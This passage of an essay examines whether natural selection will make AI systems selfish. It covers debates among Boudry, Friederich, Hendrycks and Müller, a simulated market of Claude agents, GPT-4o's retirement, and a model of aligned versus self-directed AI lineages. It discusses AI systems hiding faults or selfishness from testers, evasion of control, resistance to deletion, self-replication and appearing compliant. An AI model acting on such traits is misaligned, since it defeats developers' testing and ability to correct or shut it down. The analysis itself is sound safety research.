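This means that "AI systems will become selfish" does not follow from "AI systems undergo selection". But it does not show that the selected systems will be safe, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for lethality. Buyers may also want persistence traits. A company that leaves an agent working overnight will prefer one that restarts after a crash and finds another route when a server is down. Buyers choose these features because they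 make the agent last longer. Whether the features also make the agent harder for its owner to stop depends on how the developer built them.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development is only marginally Darwinian because companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which tangles the lines of descent. They note that bacteria exchange genes too. But those genes often confer antibiotic resistance, which is a reason not to take comfort from tangled lineages. If the replicator is a trait or a training method, borrowing between companies could spread a persistence trait to lineages that would never have developed it on their own.

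Hendrycks answers the domestication argument by suggesting that an AI system that is already somewhat selfish, and understands how people select models, might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that, to count as natural selection, the deception would have to increase over many generations of systems without developers noticing and selecting against it. They are right that selection does not explain the first deceiver. But a single round of testing can leave the released population full of hidden faults, and those faults can come from ordinary accidents of training. Whether developers can find the faults matters more than whether the process is called Darwinian.

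### Many selectors and imperfect control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reopened the dispute in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on evolvable AI, their term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. Boudry and Friederich make a similar distinction between domesticated and feral systems, so the two sides disagree mostly about how near ecosystem scenarios are.

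Their main objection, as Boudry reports it, is that farmers select animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of the milk, which have little to do with whether the farmer stays in charge, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This supports his claim that ability does not automatically bring a wish to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that can run code and use other people's computers.

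Müller and colleagues also argue that control is spread across many selectors. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its model may then select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and criminals may select for skill at carrying out attacks. Boudry agrees but denies that this is blind selection, because people still choose the traits, as they did when thousands of medieval farmers bred crops with no central plan and when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He adds that selectors with different tastes should pull AI systems in different directions, as they did with dogs, which makes convergence on one selfish type less likely.

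That last point holds unless a trait is useful under most of the criteria, as spores are useful against most hazards. Low cost and general ability are probably such traits, since nearly everyone who chooses a model wants them. Resistance to deletion is not such a trait, because most users want to be able to delete programs they no longer find useful.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the future spread of a language model in use does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. By contrast, a moth whose wing pattern fools predators has more offspring, so the deception helps its genes spread, even though neither they nor the moth intend anything. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems do not face survival pressures.

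The claim is plausible for an ordinary conversation, but it fails when someone decides which models to release or withdraw, because a model that misleads its testers is more likely to pass. Drexler's observation doesn't solve this problem, because developers reuse training procedures that produce successful models. A procedure that produces well-hidden faults can therefore spread even if each model lasts only a few months.

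### A market in which accuracy collapsed

The argument about breeders assumes that people mostly get the traits they select for. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a trait that nobody pays for. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent did the same calculation, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer.

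In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the program chose one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude write a variation of its prompt. The researchers never told the agents about the payments and gave them no feedback or memory, so no agent could plan to stay solvent.

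In the market where errors were costly, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% on average over ten runs. In the market where tokens were costly, the average agent's output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. No rule in this second market penalised accuracy, but prompts that led the model to work through the sum used more tokens, so the agents with those prompts went bankrupt. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

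Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments, in which the program replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant. Claude's rewriting of the prompts may make agents more careful, so the collapse in the token market probably happened despite the rewriting.

The experiment does not involve self-protection, and its designers built in copying, which real agents mostly lack. But it shows that buyers can change a trait they never considered if it is linked to one they pay for. Boudry's expectation that markets will breed docile systems therefore needs evidence about how traits are linked as well as about what buyers prefer. If the ability to work around obstacles helps agents finish long tasks and also makes them harder to interrupt, customers who pay for finished tasks could end up with both traits. Nobody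 has measured how strong that link is in commercial agents. The market that charged for errors also suggests a remedy, since a trait usually stops getting worse once somebody checks it and penalizes lapses.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. It can't do so once it has published the weights, because copies are then on other people's machines. Publishing the weights therefore makes a model very persistent, and equally hard to recall whether it is docile or dangerous.

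Defence traits in the full sense become likely only when somebody tries to remove the copies and removes some kinds more often than others. Suppose a social media platform deletes accounts that criminals run with an open-weights model. Each week the platform removes 90% of the accounts using the original model, but only 50% of those using a version altered to write more like a person. The criminals then replace the lost accounts with copies of the survivors. If 1% of the accounts use the altered version at the start, the odds that an account uses it grow fivefold each week, and after three weeks about 56% of the accounts do.

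Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect control on evolving AI to select for evasion, as antibiotics select for resistance in bacteria. Boudry would rightly call the criminals in this example breeders. The platform faces an evasive population either way, but the distinction matters when people try to end the problem. If police arrest the criminals, the copying stops, whereas influenza spreads without breeders.

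A system that copied itself without supervision would have no such weak point. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems competing in this way would be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he doubts that such agents would cause a catastrophe, because defenders have contained computer viruses for decades, including some that rewrite their own code. He also expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down escaped ones. The malware record is encouraging, though it concerns programs that cannot plan. Boudry and Friederich note that escaped systems with foresight might direct their own evolution. Selection would then be less blind, and the argument from goals would be a better guide to their behaviour.

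It is therefore important to recognise when people are losing control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think regulators will find it hard to use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until it is expressed as measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model can evolve, alongside the usual checks for bias or dangerous abilities.

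### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for its warm conversational manner, shows how a model can last longer because of its effect on users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, including some who regarded the older model as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026 and did not bring it back.

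Users' attachment to a model can make it profitable for the developer to keep running it. Suppose a model costs $3 million a month to run, and 200,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would cancel if they lost it. The company keeps the model because retiring it would lose $4 million a month in revenue. If the number who would cancel falls to 100,000, the revenue at stake falls to $2 million and the company retires the model. A model that inspires attachment therefore stays in service longer than an equally capable one that doesn't, even if it has no representation of its own future.

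GPT-4o supports the possibility claim if users missed its manner, though their habits and dislike of GPT-5 probably also played a part in the protest. GPT-4o's manner was a persistence trait in the same sense as the usefulness of wheat, and nothing suggests that the model set out to produce the protest. But this is a single case, and people remember it because the protest was unusual. OpenAI removed several other models from ChatGPT at the same time, and far fewer people campaigned for those. The trait also kept GPT-4o available for only about six more months before OpenAI removed it again.

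To count as cumulative selection, the trait would have to pass to later models and spread because of the advantage it gave. There is a hint of this, since OpenAI responded to the complaints by making GPT-5 warmer as well. That would mean a different model inherited the trait because its developers wanted to please their customers. To tell whether this was more than an ordinary product revision, one would need to compare many models and know how much user attachment influenced which features developers carried forward.

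### When people restore the systems that helped them

The GPT-4o protest was a small case of people restoring a system because they liked how it had treated them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, modelled mathematically what would happen if people did this regularly. Their model has lineages of AI systems, each a set of running copies with shared weights and infrastructure. A copy can spend some of its resources on a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or spend everything on its own replication, which they call self-directed behaviour.

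Aligned copies leave fewer successors in normal times. But a lineage's copies share so much that a single failure or a coordinated shutdown can hit them all at once, and people may then prefer to restore the copies that helped them. Helping people therefore works as insurance. A lineage that never helps can grow fastest for years and then lose everything, while one that always helps gives up some growth in every cycle. The lineages that grow fastest over the long run often mix the two strategies.

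Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and release, c the fraction of its resources that an aligned copy gives up, and s the chance that people restore an aligned copy. They restore a self-directed copy by mistake with a chance of 1 − s. Let k be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. If people offer no reward apart from restoration, selection favours this share of aligned behaviour:

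aligned share = p ÷ c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + k) ÷ (2s − 1)

A result below zero means no alignment, and a result above one means complete alignment. Suppose p is 2% and c is 5%. If the lineage cannot restore itself at all, the aligned share is 40% when people always restore the right copies, about 28% when they are right 90% of the time, and zero when they are right less than about 78% of the time. If people always restore the right copies, the aligned share falls to zero once the lineage can restore itself about 41% as well as people can.

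Selection favours helpful behaviour only if people direct their help to the right lineages and those lineages continue to need it. Rewards in normal times strengthen this effect, and if they make up for what a lineage loses by helping, selection favours complete alignment. But helping people in general is not enough, because benefits that reach every lineage equally give no advantage to the lineage that provided them.

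The second condition holds today, since AI companies supply the computers and electricity and decide whether to restart systems. Lo and Zhao expect it to weaken if AI systems become able to restore themselves, or become so numerous that each gets little help from people. The ability to recover without people is a persistence trait, and in the model it removes the advantage of being helpful.

Accuracy is a more immediate problem. GPT-4o's users rewarded a model they liked, but a model people like doesn't always benefit them. Checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits, so individuals have a reason to leave it to others. Lo and Zhao find that even strong penalties can backfire when evaluation is imperfect, because they can make appearing compliant or evading control more advantageous than complying. They also find that alignment established by restrictions erodes after the restrictions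 end, unless people keep favouring it.

These results come from equations with assumed costs and failure rates, and no one has estimated the values for real AI systems. The accuracy requirement can still be compared with the test of 1,000 models, which passed 90% of the sound models and 20% of the faulty ones among the original candidates. If a lineage cannot restore itself, only the ratio of these rates matters, so they correspond to an accuracy of about 82% (0.9 ÷ 1.1) in Lo and Zhao's terms. With the figures above, that supports an aligned share of about 12%. Among the survivors, the same test would pass the remaining faulty models at least as often as the sound ones. If people kept using only that test to decide which systems to restore, helpful behaviour would no longer bring any advantage.
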